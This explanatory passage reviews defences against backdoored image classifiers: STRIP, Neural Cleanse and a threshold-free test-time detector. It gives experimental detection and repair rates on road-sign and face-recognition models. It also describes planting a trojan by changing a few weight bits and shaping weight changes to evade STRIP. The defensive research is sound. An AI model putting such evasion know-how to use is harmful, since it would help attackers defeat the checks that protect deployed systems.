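An offline check also leaves time to decide what to do. When STRIP rejects a picture of a road sign, the car still has to act, and STRIP doesn't supply the right label. Wang and colleagues suggest that a run-time filter could give a rejected input a "safe" label, depending on the application. A face recogniser at a door can treat a suspicious visitor as a stranger, but it is harder to think of a label that is always safe for a road sign.

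An offline verdict applies only to the model as it was when scanned. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* points out that an attacker who tampers with a model after deployment bypasses every offline inspection. The review describes an experiment in which changing 84 bits, out of the 88 million that store an 18-layer network's weights, was enough to plant a trojan. The experimenters worked out which bits to change but didn't carry out the attack on a computer's memory. A run-time check might still detect such a trojan, but another team cited in the review chose its weight changes so that the trojan would evade STRIP.

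Unlike a scan, a run-time check can also detect an attack as it happens and keep a copy of the triggered image. Without such a copy, a defender who relies on Neural Cleanse has only a reconstruction of the trigger, which may look nothing like the real one.

### From a reconstructed trigger to a run-time check

Some users can't reject a trojaned model. Wang and colleagues mention those with an unusual task that no other supplier covers, and those who lack the original data to train a replacement. These users have to keep the model running while they repair it, and they can use the result of the offline scan to protect themselves in the meantime.

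The simplest result to carry over from the scan to the run-time check is the target label. A successful attack always produces that label, so the run-time check can ignore images given any other label. If a million clean traffic signs are spread evenly over 43 labels, about 23,000 will get the target label, and at an FRR of 1% STRIP will raise about 230 false alarms instead of 10,000. The saving is smaller if clean images of the target class are naturally stable under blending, as stop signs are, and it disappears if the scan named the wrong label.

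The reconstructed trigger allows a more specific test. Neural Cleanse's own filter measures how strongly an image activates the neurons that respond to the reconstruction. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version that doesn't need a threshold. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the target label was "truck". The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images from every class except trucks and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. The defender then fits a statistical model to each class's activations, and another to those of clean trucks.

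When the network labels a new image "truck", the check finds which of these models best fits the image's activations. A real truck should best fit the model of clean trucks. A plane carrying the attacker's trigger should better fit the model of stamped planes, even if the real trigger looks different from the reconstruction, because both tend to activate the same neurons at that depth. In that case, the check rejects the label and reports that the image probably shows a plane. The defender needs 100 clean images per class and fits the statistical models in advance, which is the slow part.

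Li and colleagues compared their check with Neural Cleanse's filter and STRIP on an 18-layer network. They poisoned either one source class or all nine, so each cell of the table gives two results. Their check raised no false alarms, while the other two methods ran at false alarm rates of about 5 to 6%.

| Trigger | Li and colleagues: caught | Neural Cleanse filter: caught | STRIP: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
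| Chessboard pattern added to the image | 99.2%, 99.97% | 98.6%, 99.6% | 8.2%, 2.2% |
| One altered pixel | 98.1%, 94.5% | 80.9%, 90.4% | 13.3%, 15.6% |
| 3 × 3 white square | 98.5%, 99.9% | 0%, 86.4% | 0.9%, 0.1% |

STRIP caught at most 15.6% of the triggered images, and on three of the six attacks it did no better than random flagging. Li and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to the network and the attack settings, and say it works better in the conditions its inventors used. The filter built from Neural Cleanse's reconstruction failed completely on one white-square attack, even though the reconstructed pattern worked on 99.7% of source images.

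The new check also correctly identified the original class for 63 to 89% of triggered images. A car could use that label instead of only raising an alarm, but the labels are wrong far too often to rely on for road signs.

Li and colleagues considered only cases in which the offline scan had already found the trojan and identified the right target label. For the chessboard trigger, they scanned with a detector built for patterns added to the image rather than with Neural Cleanse. If a trigger is too large for the scan to flag, the defender has no reason to suspect the target label and nothing to build the filter from. A filter based on Neural Cleanse therefore has the same limit on trigger size, but STRIP does not because it runs separately.

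### From a run-time alarm back to the model

Gao and colleagues also propose, in their later paper, that a user who gets an alarm should inspect the input, try to identify the trigger and then fix the model. This is the only way a defender without the training data can obtain the real trigger.

Having the attacker's real trigger can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the Trojan Square face recogniser by switching off the neurons that responded most to a reconstructed trigger. With 30% of neurons off, the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images, but the reconstruction worked on only 10.1%. A defender who tested only with the reconstruction would have thought the repair had nearly succeeded.

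Their preferred repair, retraining the network to ignore the trigger, depends less on an exact copy.

| Model | Attack success after retraining with the reconstruction | Attack success after retraining with the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| GTSRB | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| YouTube Face | 6.70% | 0% |
| PubFig | 6.09% | 1.41% |
| Trojan Square | 3.70% | 0% |
| Trojan Watermark | 0% | 0% |

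The real trigger mattered most for the face recognisers. A defender who catches an attack with STRIP still has to separate the trigger from the picture, because STRIP doesn't locate it. If the trigger is an opaque sticker, the defender can often do this by eye, or use SentiNet's heatmap to narrow the search. A faint overlay is much harder to separate from a single photograph, so the defender may have to collect several triggered images and look for what they have in common.
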